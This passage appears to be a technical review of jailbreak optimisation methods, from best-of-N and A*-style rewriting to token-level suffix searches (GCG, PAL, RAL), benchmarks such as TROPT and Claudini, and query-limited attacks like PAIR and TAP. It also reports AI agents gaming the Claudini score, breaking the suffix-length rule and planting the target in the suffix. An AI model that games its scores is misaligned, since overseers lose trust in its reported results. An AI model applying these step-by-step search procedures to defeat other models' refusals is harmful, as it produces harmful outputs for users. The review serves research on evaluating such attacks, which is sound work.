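Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, apply best-of-N selection directly to jailbreaks. In their attack, LIAR, a small language model writes N different endings for a request. The attack sends each version to the target model and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove this bound on the gap between LIAR and an optimal attacker:

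```
gap  ≤  KL(optimal attacker ‖ proposer) / (N − 1)
```

The bound shrinks towards zero as N grows, and Beetham and colleagues conclude that LIAR "provably approaches an optimal jailbreak". However, the proof first replaces each score with the logarithm of its percentile among the proposer's candidates, which preserves the order of the candidates but changes the distances between them. The gap is therefore a difference in these transformed values, not in success rates or the original scores.

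In these units the gap is small for almost any attack. If no two candidates tie, the percentile of the best of N has the same distribution as the largest of N uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that number averages exactly −1/N. The average gap is therefore 1/N for every target model and proposer, even if no prompt works.

For example, suppose the only successful ending has a probability of one in a million and LIAR tries 100 endings. The divergence is 13.8, so the theorem puts the gap below 0.14, and the actual gap is about 0.01. The attack still fails at least 99.99% of the time, because its best candidate is usually near the 99th percentile, which isn't high enough to succeed.

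LIAR did much better than that in practice because its proposer often wrote something that worked. Averaged over six target models, it succeeded on 33% of requests with one try, 60% with ten and 79% with 100, judged by a check for refusal phrases. If every request had the same 33% chance on each try, ten tries would have reached 98%. The shortfall suggests that almost any ending works for some combinations of model and request while hardly any work for others, in which case most of the extra tries go to the hard ones.

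### A*-inspired rewriting

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Dive into Ambiguity*, describe an iterated search that rewrites simple questions until a model answers them wrongly. They take the idea from A*, a 1968 algorithm for finding the cheapest route through a network such as a road map. A* ranks each place n by:

```
f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) = cost of the route so far
h(n) = estimated cost of the rest
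```

If h never overestimates the remaining distance, A* is certain to find the shortest route. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination meets this condition. No such estimate exists for prompts, because nobody knows how many rewrites it will take to produce an error. Wang and Huang acknowledge this and call their method "A*-inspired". It keeps A*'s queue of promising candidates but is not guaranteed to find the shortest route.

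Their cost function combines three distances, and lower is better:

```
f(x) = α·d_edit + β·d_cent + λ·d_out

d_edit = edit distance from the original question, divided by its length
d_cent = distance of the prompt from the centre of a group of paraphrases
d_out  = distance of the model's answer from a chosen wrong answer
```

The program computes the last two distances from embeddings of whole texts. The third distance gives an attacker with text-only access a graded score. If the chosen wrong answer is "Sydney", a reply that mentions both Sydney and Canberra should score better than one that mentions only Canberra. But if the model answers "Canberra" to every rewrite, the attacker learns almost nothing from the score.

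The search chooses among three levels of rewriting. At Level 1, one language model makes small changes, such as swapping synonyms or reordering a sentence. At Level 2, two models write separate versions and a third combines them. At Level 3, several models revise their versions in response to each other's before a final merge. Another step checks whether the result has drifted from the original question and repairs it if so.

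The choice of level depends on semantic dispersion, γ, which is the average distance of the current candidates from their centre:

```
γ_t = (1/N) Σ ‖v_i − v̄‖
```

Here v_i is the embedding of candidate i at step t and v̄ is the average of all N embeddings. Wang and Huang expect γ to fall as the search goes on, which they call semantic collapse. Their rule is to rewrite cautiously while γ is high and more aggressively once it is low.

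### The semantic-collapse theorem

The argument for collapse rests on three assumptions:

1. Each step brings every candidate closer to the centre, multiplying its distance by at most L, where L is less than 1.
2. Every new candidate is a small modification of the best previous prompt, at most δ edits away.
3. An edit moves the embedding by at most K.

From these, Wang and Huang derive the recurrence:

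```
γ_(t+1)  ≤  L·γ_t + K·δ
```

For illustration, take L = 0.7, Kδ = 0.06 and a starting dispersion of 0.8. The first step gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.06 = 0.62. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on γ | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The bound falls quickly and levels off at Kδ/(1 − L), which here is 0.2.

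The theorem's first assumption is that candidates grow alike, so the theorem doesn't explain why they do. Averaging that assumption over all the candidates gives γ_(t+1) ≤ L·γ_t, with no extra term, so dispersion would fall to zero. The proof gets its extra term by applying the assumption to a set of unobserved "ideal" candidates, then adding an error for the difference between these and the real ones.

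The second and third assumptions are enough to limit dispersion without any contraction. Every new candidate lies within Kδ of the same parent, and so does their average, so no candidate can be more than 2Kδ from the average. This bound holds from the first step. In the example it is 0.12, which is below the theorem's limit of 0.2.

A slightly more careful argument halves this bound. The average is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to the candidates, so its mean squared distance is no larger than the parent's, which is at most (Kδ)². The mean distance, γ, is therefore at most Kδ, or 0.06. The recurrence's bound, L·γ_t + Kδ, is never smaller than Kδ, so it doesn't improve on the bound that follows from having a single parent.

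Under this simpler bound, the candidates in each round are close together because they are all small changes to one prompt. This is as true in round 1 as in round 20, so the bound doesn't imply a gradual collapse. The search can still move far from its starting point. If the best prompt moves by 0.06 each round, it can travel 1.2 in twenty rounds while γ never exceeds 0.06.

Wang and Huang also state a lower bound. In the example, where the extra term is always 0.06, this bound would prevent γ from settling below 0.2. The recurrence can't show this, because it only limits γ from above. If all the candidates are identical, γ is zero at every step and the recurrence is still satisfied.

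According to a separate theorem about Level 3, merging several rewrites never lowers the chance of an error. The proof assumes that the merged prompt keeps every feature that could cause an error and adds at least one more. But a real merge might remove the phrase that had caused the error.

### Whether repeated rewriting contracts

Contraction is still a reasonable hypothesis, with some evidence from outside attacks. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it with the same instruction. When the instruction was to paraphrase, the texts settled into a stable region of meaning and their dispersion fell. When the instruction was to negate, the texts kept moving without settling into a stable region. Both results came from the same model, so L depends on the instruction, and an attacker can't assume that L is below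 1.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase sentences fifteen times in a row. The wording tended to settle into a two-step cycle, with each version resembling the one two steps earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact repeat, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The candidates in each round also became less varied. Changing the instruction at random or alternating between four models didn't break the cycle.

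Tacheny saw no cycles, but the two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured differences in wording. A text can alternate between two wordings while keeping the same meaning.

Neither experiment tested a search. At each round, Wang and colleagues kept the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability, which favours familiar wording. An attack instead keeps the paraphrase with the best score, even if its wording is unusual. Both experiments also followed a single text over time, whereas γ measures the spread of candidates within one round.

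### Results of the A*-inspired search

Wang and Huang tested their method on 128 commonsense questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The search had up to twenty attempts per question. These are the percentages of questions on which it produced an error:

| Setting | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost function** | | | | | |
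| Random | 18.0 | 23.4 | 28.9 | 53.1 | 46.1 |
| Edit distance | 22.7 | 26.6 | 28.9 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
| Distance from centre | 22.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| Output distance | 27.3 | 25.8 | 32.8 | 58.6 | 44.5 |
| All three | 21.1 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 58.6 | 49.2 |
| **Choice of level** | | | | | |
| Quadratic schedule | 39.8 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 60.2 | 57.0 |
| Linear schedule | 39.8 | 39.8 | 40.6 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
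| Softmax schedule | 36.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| Always Level 3 | 41.4 | 46.1 | – | 62.5 | 59.4 |

The cost function made only a modest difference. The "random" setting also rewrites the question, but ranks candidates by their distance from a randomly chosen point. Averaged over the five models, it succeeded on 33.9% of the 128 questions. Output distance, the best alternative, succeeded on 37.8%, or five more questions. Two of the guided settings did worse than the random one on Llama 2, although Wang and Huang say that every guided setting consistently beat it.

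The weights α, β and λ had a surprisingly erratic effect. With all three set to 1, the search succeeded on 33.6% of questions. Halving or doubling β alone cut this to 15.6%. The best of 27 combinations will look good partly by luck, and such a sharp peak suggests this one might do worse on new questions.

The schedules, which use γ to choose the rewriting level, had much higher success rates than the runs that compared cost functions. On GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of this gain probably came from more aggressive rewriting rather than the timing of the levels, because always using Level 3 did slightly better than any schedule. The evidence for scheduling is better on the open models, where the softmax schedule, which chooses levels at random with a preference that depends on γ, beat constant Level 3 by 11 points on Qwen and 16 on Llama 2. Wang and Huang overlook this when they say the fixed level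 did best on every model.

One argument for scheduling is that it is cheaper, because Level 3 uses more calls to language models. This is true for the same number of attempts, but an attacker who pays by the call might see no saving. On GPT-4.1, constant Level 3 reached 40.6% after an average of 418 calls, while the quadratic schedule reached 39.8% after 466.

The measurements of dispersion also fit badly with the theory behind the schedules. Dispersion settled faster with scheduling than without it, yet success was higher. If falling dispersion were holding the search back, a successful schedule should have slowed the fall. Perhaps the candidates were converging on wordings that worked, in which case a low γ would be a sign of progress.

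There is a further problem with the quadratic schedule, which did best of the three on the commercial models. As printed, it reverses the stated rule. It rescales dispersion to a number g between 0 and 1 and gives the levels these weights:

```
Level 1:  (1 − g)^2
Level 2:  1 − 2·|g − 1/2|
Level 3:  g^2
```

When dispersion is at its lowest, g is 0 and the search always chooses Level 1, the most cautious, although under the rule it should choose Level 3. At g = 0.2, the printed weights give Level 1 a probability of 59% and Level 3 only 4%. The linear schedule orders the levels correctly, but its three probabilities usually add up to more than 1 and need rescaling.

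The call counts suggest that the quadratic formula is a misprint. On GPT-4.1, the quadratic schedule used 78% as many calls as constant Level 3 over the first five attempts and 94% as many over the last five. One would expect this increase if the search moved towards Level 3 as dispersion fell. If the program did follow the printed formula, the best schedule on the commercial models did the opposite of what the theory recommends.

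Increasing the number of variants per step from 5 to 15 left the success rate at about 29%. Independent and varied variants should have given the search more to choose from, so either the extra ones were near-copies or the cost function couldn't identify the good ones.

Changing the proposer had a much larger effect. Wang and Huang used a language model to label the techniques in successful rewrites, such as a question that presupposes something, then gave the proposer one label as a hint. Success within twenty attempts rose from 28.9% to 62.9%. With five hints it was 31.8%, and with ten it was 43.4%. The size of the single-hint effect is uncertain because the labels came from rewrites that had already worked, and Wang and Huang don't describe a separate set of questions for testing the hints. Still, a larger effect makes sense, because a hint can make a rare kind of rewrite common, whereas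 selecting the best of five can make it at most five times as likely.

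## Experiments at equal computing cost, with and without gradients

A search that tests its candidates on the real model benefits from a gradient only if the gradient leads it to better candidates. Researchers can measure that benefit on open-weight models by running searches with and without gradients on the same computing budget. All the searches in this section change single tokens, usually in a suffix after the request.

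### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion designed one of the simplest gradient-free attacks. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), the search works like this:

1. Add a suffix of fixed length to the request.
2. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position with random ones.
3. Measure the log-probability that the reply starts with a chosen token, such as "Sure".
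4. Keep the change if the log-probability has risen, and otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 2.

Replacing several tokens at once can uncover pairs of neighbouring tokens that work only together, but a random block is also likely to overwrite tokens that were already helping. The version that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested therefore starts with blocks of four tokens and shortens them during the search. It draws a completely new suffix after 50 steps without progress.

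The attack's early scores are weak evidence that the search helps. In 2024 the attack had a 100% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Andriushchenko and colleagues got the same result with their hand-written prompt template alone.

### Genetic search

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, keep a whole population of suffixes and breed new ones from the best. They look for a single suffix that works on many requests:

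1. Create 10, 20 or 30 random suffixes.
2. Add each one to 50 randomly chosen requests and score the replies.
3. Copy the best fifth of the suffixes into the next generation.
4. Draw two suffixes at random and make the better one a parent. Choose a second parent in the same way.
5. Cut both parents at the same random point and swap their tails.
6. Replace some tokens in the offspring at random.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the new generation is full, then return to step 2.

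If the parents are A B C D E F and U V W X Y Z, cutting both after the third token and swapping their endings gives A B C X Y Z and U V W D E F. This can join a useful beginning to a useful ending in one step, but it can also separate tokens that worked only as a pair.

The score is the similarity between the reply's embedding and that of a desired opening. Like Wang and Huang's output distance, it needs only the text of the reply and can reward partial progress. But the search takes many queries. Over 100 generations, it used 10 × 50 × 100 = 50,000 queries with the smallest population and 150,000 with the largest.

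In 2023 Lapid and colleagues reported average success rates between 94% and 99% on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models are now old, and the test was lenient. The researchers told the models how to begin their replies, then counted a reply as a success if it began that way and contained none of five refusal phrases. Llama 2 passed this test on 16% of requests without any attack.

### Search guided by a substitute model

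An attacker who can't compute the target's gradient can compute one on another model instead. This is the idea behind the attack in *PAL* (2024), by Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues:

1. Compute the gradient on an open substitute model.
2. Use it to shortlist tokens and draw candidate swaps, as GCG does.
3. Discard the candidates that score badly on the substitute.
4. Query the target with the rest and keep the one with the best score there.
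5. Optionally, train the substitute on the target's replies so that the two models' losses agree more closely.

The substitute model helps only if its loss is similar to the target model's. Sitawarin and colleagues expect this similarity to be common, partly because developers train many open models on the output of commercial ones.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues also use a substitute to save queries in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), but their search keeps a buffer of good prompts instead of just the best one. It can then continue from another prompt if the best one stops improving. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested QCG, a version without the substitute. At each step, it tries 1,024 random single-token changes on the target and keeps a buffer of the 128 best prompts found so far.

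### The TROPT benchmark

Ben-Tov and Sharif used their toolbox, TROPT, to compare fourteen of these search algorithms, or optimisers, at finding a twenty-token suffix that would make a compliant opening as likely as possible. The targets were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. On each model, every optimiser attacked each of 15 harmful instructions three times, from different random starting points. That makes 180 runs per optimiser and 2,520 in all.

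Each run could use up to 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, roughly the cost of one standard GCG run. The counting rule comes from *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), by Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues. For a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens, it is:

```
forward pass   ≈  2 × N × L  operations
backward pass  ≈  4 × N × L  operations
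```

Testing a candidate takes one forward pass. Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use as much computation as testing three candidates. GCG tests 512 candidates per step, so the gradient accounts for 3/515, or 0.6%, of its computation. A gradient-free search therefore saves almost no computation by omitting the gradient, and any difference in results comes from the choice of candidates.

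For each task, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks:

| Optimiser | Source of candidates | Candidates per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient shortlist | 128 | About 3 |
| MAC | Gradient shortlist, averaging gradients over successive steps | 256 | About 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist | 512 | About 4.5 |
| RAL | Random swaps | 32 | About 5 |
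| AutoPrompt, ARCA, GASLITE | Other gradient shortlists | Varies | Above the bottom five |
| Random search, QCG | Random blocks or swaps | 128 and 1,024 | Below RAL, above the bottom five |
| GBDA, PEZ | Continuous optimisation, converted to tokens | Varies | Near the bottom |
| BEAST, AdvDecoding | Likely next tokens from a language model | Varies | Near the bottom |
| HotFlip | The gradient's top choice, untested | 1 | Last |

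BEAST and AdvDecoding build the suffix one token at a time and stop when it is complete. They used less than a tenth of the budget, so their low ranks partly reflect shorter searches. They ranked higher at smaller budgets, but still below PAL, MAC and RAL.

The critical difference is the smallest gap in mean rank that counts as statistically significant. For k optimisers and n tasks it is:

```
CD = q × √( k(k + 1) / 6n )
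   = 3.35 × √( 14 × 15 / (6 × 180) )
   ≈ 1.48
```

Here q is a constant that accounts for testing every pair of optimisers at the 5% level. PAL's lead over GCG is just large enough to be significant. The gap of about 0.5 between GCG and RAL is far too small to be significant, although this doesn't prove the two are equally good.

The formula treats the 180 tasks as independent, but three runs on the same model and instruction are likely to give similar results. Counting each set of three runs as one task would leave 60 tasks and raise the critical difference to about 2.6, which is more than PAL's lead over GCG or RAL. However, the test also corrects for comparing all 91 pairs, so the threshold for a single comparison planned in advance would be lower, at about 1.5 with 60 tasks.

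### PAL and RAL

RAL comes from the same work as PAL but replaces the gradient with random numbers, so it shortlists tokens at random and relies entirely on testing them. In this benchmark, PAL used the target model itself as the substitute, which gave it the true gradient. PAL ranked about two places higher than RAL, which is the most direct evidence that gradients help.

The comparison is imperfect because PAL tested 128 candidates per step and RAL only 32, so RAL could take about four times as many steps on the same computing budget. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the settings from the original work, and it isn't clear which method the difference favours.

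The gradient's advantage is also modest compared with the effect of ordinary settings. PAL and GCG both had the true gradient and differed only in details such as the number of candidates, yet PAL ranked about 1.5 places higher. Removing the gradient from PAL lowered its rank by about two places. RAL, which used no gradient, was statistically tied with GCG.

HotFlip, by contrast, uses the gradient but never tests its choices against the real loss, and it performed significantly worse than every other optimiser. Testing candidates evidently matters more than using a gradient to choose them, at least on this task.

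The ranking changed little at a third of the budget (correlation 0.98) or a tenth (0.91). At a thirtieth, the correlation fell to 0.58, but PAL remained first and HotFlip last.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also repeated the experiment on four embedding models used for search. Here the attacker adds a suffix to a passage so that the passage appears near the top of the results for a chosen topic. The ranking of attack methods had a correlation of 0.94 with the earlier one. PAL, MAC and GCG took the first three places, so the best gradient-free method ranked slightly below GCG.

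### Harder targets

A second comparison at equal cost was much less favourable to gradient-free search. *Claudini* (2026), by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, tested 33 published methods on a task with no harmful content. A fifteen-token suffix had to make the model output ten tokens chosen at random. Each run had 10^17 operations, and the results are averages over five models:

| Method | Uses gradients | Mean loss per token |
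|---|---|---|
| Best method designed by an AI agent | Yes | 1.85 |
| GCG, tuned settings | Yes | 3.26 |
| GCG, standard settings | Yes | 4.43 |
| Genetic search | No | 10.51 |
| Random search | No | 12.33 |
| RAILS | No | 13.01 |

A loss of 4.43 means a typical probability of about 1.2% for each target token, and a loss of 10.51 means about 0.003%. Guessing uniformly from Qwen's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.9. On Qwen, genetic search reached 10.76 and random search 12.03, so neither made much progress towards the target.

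The smaller budget is unlikely to explain the difference from TROPT, where the ranking barely changed at 10^17 operations. The target is a more likely reason. Many suffixes probably make a compliant opening a little more likely, so random swaps often help. Very few would make an arbitrary string of tokens more likely, and a gradient is more useful when good candidates are rare. However, Panfilov and colleagues didn't test RAL, which did better than random search in TROPT and may have done so here too.

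The poor result for RAILS contrasts with the report by Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, that this gradient-free random search is as effective as gradient-based attacks. They measured success at jailbreaking, and they credit a new loss and a way of choosing among earlier candidates that better predicts real success. Neither would necessarily improve the standard loss on random strings, so both findings could be true. Still, the poor result suggests that RAILS isn't a strong general-purpose optimiser.

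RAILS can also search for one prompt against several models at once, even if those models split text into tokens differently. Nurlanov and colleagues can do this because they add the models' scores. An attacker can't simply add gradients from models with different vocabularies, since those gradients are over different lists of tokens. Tests on one model at a time don't measure this advantage.

The same experiment also tested disputed improvements to GCG. The ranking rule from *TAO-Attack*, which separates direction from step size, reached a loss of 3.26 with its original settings, clearly better than standard GCG. *Faster-GCG*, which penalises distant tokens, did much worse, at about 10.8. But tuning GCG's settings also lowered its loss to 3.26, so a new method may beat standard GCG because of better settings. This also limits the conclusions from TROPT, because its optimisers mostly ran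 with their published settings.

### Predicted gradients

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* predicts gradients by applying a linear formula to the model's activations at one layer, so the attack needs no backward pass. Fitting the formula does require true gradients. The researchers ran GCG on 80 requests, saved 26 versions of each suffix and made seven random variants of every version, which gave 16,640 training examples including the originals.

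On 320 new requests, the attack using predicted gradients succeeded 50.9% of the time against Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 49.4% for GCG with true gradients. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 19.4% and 17.2%. Both differences could be due to chance. Predicted gradients also produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second as GCG, excluding settings where neither method worked.

By the operation count above, removing the gradient from a step with 512 candidates should save less than 1%. The gain was much larger, which suggests that these runs tested far fewer candidates per step or that the software handled the backward pass inefficiently. The researchers used the default number of candidates but don't say what it was.

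*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* also leaves unclear how much the predictions contributed. Its only gradient-free baseline was a single random suffix with no search, which succeeded on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama 2. The paper doesn't include a version of GCG that tests random swaps and keeps the best, which would be similar to RAL. Given RAL's results in TROPT, such a version might have performed nearly as well as the predicted gradients, and it would have needed no training.

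### Optimisers designed by AI agents

Panfilov and colleagues also used AI agents to design new optimisers. An agent received the code and results of the 33 existing methods. It then wrote a new method, ran it on a fixed budget and examined the result, repeating this for about 100 rounds. The agents had full access to the target models, and their best methods all used gradients.

The strongest evidence comes from models that the agents hadn't worked on. Methods developed on random strings were then tested on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. The attacker tried to make it output a single harmless word. The best new methods succeeded in 100% of the 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning.

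In another experiment, the agents worked directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. In the second of two independent runs, the best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The first run is harder to interpret because the paper gives its best method's success rate as 75% in one place and 40% in another.

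Most of the new methods combined existing ideas and adjusted their settings. Two agents built on different models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination. It optimises mixtures of tokens, gradually making each mixture sparser, and alters the gradient to give more weight to the skip connections. Continuous optimisation can therefore work well, even though GBDA and PEZ did poorly in TROPT.

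The existing methods were important to this success. The Claude agent reduced the training loss to 0.12 with the full library, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access.

Some agents also found ways to improve the score without improving the search. One used longer suffixes than the rules allowed and started new runs from the best suffix of earlier ones. This cut the training loss sharply but didn't help on held-out targets.

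Because the suffix had room for fifteen tokens and the target had only ten, a GPT-5.5 agent put the target itself in the starting suffix. The loss on new targets fell to 0.04 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 7.62 for standard GCG. Panfilov and colleagues excluded this shortcut from their main comparison. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the shortcut did worse than the best tuned older method.

The shortcut also shows that a nearly perfect suffix existed for every target, and that the other searches, even gradient-guided search, didn't find it.

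### A limit on unusual text

Neither comparison required readable suffixes. Boreiko and colleagues propose comparing attacks under the same limit on how unusual their text can be, and counting the operations each attack uses.

Their measure, N-gram perplexity, comes from counting short sequences of tokens in a large collection of text. For sequences of two tokens, the formula is:

```
p(next | previous) = count(previous, next) / count(previous)

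perplexity = exp( −average of ln p over the text )
```

Suppose "capital" appears 1,000 times in the collection, followed by "of" 400 times and by "banana" once. The probability that the next word is "of" is then 0.4, and the probability that it is "banana" is 0.001. A text in which every word had a probability of 0.4 given the word before it would have a perplexity of 2.5. If every probability were 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000. The limit excludes prompts whose perplexity is too high.

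Researchers could also measure perplexity with a language model, but the result would depend on which model they chose. N-gram counts give a prompt the same score whichever model is attacked, and they show which sequences make the prompt unusual. They don't measure meaning, so a nonsensical prompt could pass if all its short sequences were common.

Such a limit would probably reject most random token swaps. It need not add much computation to a gradient-free search, which can check each candidate with a table lookup and discard unsuitable ones before running the target model. But fewer acceptable swaps would remain, and the TROPT ranking might change if methods such as BEAST, which start from likely tokens, lost a smaller share of their candidates than the others.

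### Low loss and harmful answers

TROPT's ranking measures only the likelihood of a chosen opening, so Ben-Tov and Sharif also had a classifier score the models' actual replies. The ranking by harmfulness correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by loss. This supports the comparison between optimisers, but it doesn't mean every low-loss prompt works.

In a separate experiment on Gemma-3-12B, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the optimiser the same but replaced the usual opening with one written by a version of the model that no longer refused requests. They tested each suffix on 100 requests it had not been optimised for. The new opening raised the median score by more than half, whereas changing the loss formula did not consistently improve results.

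The hand-written template from the random-search attack had a much larger effect. An unoptimised suffix of twenty exclamation marks scored 2% when added to the request and 72% inside the template. Optimising the suffix for a single request added at most about 6 points to the template's score. When the search optimised a suffix for ten requests at once, two of the template-based attacks did worse than the template alone.

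These tests used MAC instead of random search, so they don't directly measure what random search contributes. They also favour the template, which works for any request, over a suffix optimised for a single request. Even so, together with the earlier result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, they suggest that much of the original attack's success came from the template.

### Access and queries

RAL is the strongest "black-box" optimiser in TROPT, but it needs more access than that term suggests. It works on tokens directly, and in the benchmark it used the probability of every token in the chosen opening. Ben-Tov and Sharif's compatibility table lists it as compatible only with models whose weights can be downloaded. Random search and QCG can work through a text-only service if a judge supplies the score, but the benchmark didn't test them that way.

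The budget is also far larger than most attackers could use against a commercial model. It lets a gradient-free search test about as many candidates as GCG, which tests 256,000. An attacker can run these as large batches of forward passes on an open model, but on a commercial service each candidate would be a query, which the provider could charge for, count or block.

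## Experiments on rewriting with a limited number of queries

Attacks designed for text-only services make far fewer attempts than GCG, often under a hundred per request. A language model usually writes each attempt and can read the target's earlier replies first. An attacker could instead ignore those replies and use the same number of queries on fresh rewrites of the original request. Finding out whether feedback helps requires comparing the two methods with the same proposer, judge and number of queries, but very few published tests do this.

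### One refining conversation

PAIR, or Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, comes from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It works like this:

1. The proposer, a language model, receives the attacker's goal and writes a prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge marks the reply as a success or a failure.
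4. After a failure, the prompt, reply and verdict go into the proposer's conversation, and it writes another prompt.

PAIR has no selection step, because each new prompt follows the last one. The attack runs several independent conversations in parallel. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked well, and used 30 of them with at most three prompts each, for a limit of 90 queries. Thirty of those 90 queries are first attempts, made without feedback, and no prompt draws on more than two earlier replies. PAIR is therefore closer to independent sampling than its description suggests.

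In results that are now dated, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests for Vicuna-13B, 48% for GPT-4 and 4% for Llama-2-7B. The successes took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4. Both averages are below 30, so if the program sends all 30 first attempts before refining any of them, many of these successes needed no feedback.

### A pruned tree

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into a search called TAP, which compares candidates and drops the weak ones. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it as a beam search, meaning a search that keeps a fixed number of candidates, W, after each round:

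```
BRANCH   write b variations of each prompt kept so far
PRUNE    discard variations that have drifted from the goal
QUERY    send the rest to the target and score each reply from 0 to 10
PRUNE    keep the W variations with the highest scores
```

A score of 10 ends the search. In this version, each round selects only from the new variations, not the old prompts, so the best score can fall from one round to the next.

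This example round uses a harmless target, with invented replies and scores. The attacker wants a model to say that a spider has ten legs. The correct answer is eight, but spiders also have two leg-like feelers called pedipalps. The search keeps two prompts (W = 2) and writes three variations of each (b = 3). Prompt A is "What number of legs does a spider have?" and prompt B is "A spider walks on how many legs?"

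| Variation | Same question? | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: A spider has what number of legs? | Yes | Eight | 0 |
| A2: How many legs does a crab have? | No, ten is now correct | Not sent | – |
| A3: If you count them all, how many legs does a spider have? | Yes | Eight, not counting the pedipalps | 3 |
| B1: Why does a spider walk on ten legs? | No, it asserts the error | Not sent | – |
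| B2: On how many legs does a spider walk? | Yes | Eight | 0 |
| B3: Including the ones at the front, a spider walks on how many legs? | Yes | Ten with the pedipalps, though only eight are true legs | 6 |

The first pruning reduces the round from six queries to four. The second keeps B3 and A3. Ten rounds starting from one prompt would use at most 3 + 9 × 6 = 57 queries, or 38 if the first pruning always removed a third of the variations.

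Feedback helps here because the scores show which prompts are better and the replies show the proposer that pedipalps are a source of confusion. A yes-or-no judge would have scored all four variations zero, but the proposer could still have learned from the replies.

Mehrotra and colleagues found that TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7. Limiting TAP to one variation at a time reduced its success rate on GPT-4-Turbo from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, its success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but it needed nearly twice as many queries. All these versions use feedback, so the comparisons only show which way of organising that feedback works best.

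### Populations of prompts

AutoDAN (2023) applies a genetic algorithm to readable prompts. It recombines parts of good prompts and edits them at both the sentence and word level. Researchers often compare it with text-only attacks, but *LASH* (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026) points out that AutoDAN scores candidates using the target's loss, which a text-only service doesn't reveal.

GPTFuzzer, also from 2023, works with text alone. It is named after fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it mutated inputs. The search starts from a pool of jailbreak templates written by people. At each step, it picks a template, has a language model rephrase it, change its length or merge it with another, and uses a classifier to score the target model's reply. Variants that succeed join the pool. Because the initial templates are attacks that already work, GPTFuzzer's query count leaves out the effort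 of finding them.

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) presents a newer population search that keeps 24 prompts, carries the best three into the next round, and fills the other places with mutations and combinations. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe their combination step as the first in which a language model merges several attack prompts, but GPTFuzzer already had such a step.

REPRO also learns which of 58 rewriting strategies to use. The weight of each strategy s is:

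```
w_s = 0.4 × success rate × (1 + average score)
    + 0.4 × relevance to the latest failure
    + 0.2 × √( ln(all tries) / tries of s )
```

The last term favours strategies that the search has rarely tried. After 100 total tries, it adds 0.43 to a strategy tried once and 0.09 to one tried 25 times.

### Scored lists and strategy libraries

A simpler way to use feedback is to show the proposer a list of past attempts with their scores. *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ECLIPSE, in which a language model writes eight short suffixes per round for up to 50 rounds. It sees ten earlier suffixes, the five with the best scores so far and five picked at random to keep the search from getting stuck. By default, the target model is also the proposer. ECLIPSE changes only the suffix, so it falls between token searches and searches that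 rewrite whole prompts.

AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) stores descriptions of strategies that raised the score and retrieves the relevant ones for later requests. Once it had built a library, its successful attacks took an average of 8.5 queries across five Llama models, compared with 59 for TAP and 64 for PAIR.

However, building the library can take up to 360,000 queries per target model, according to Gohil (2025) in *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks*. That is 900 queries for each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

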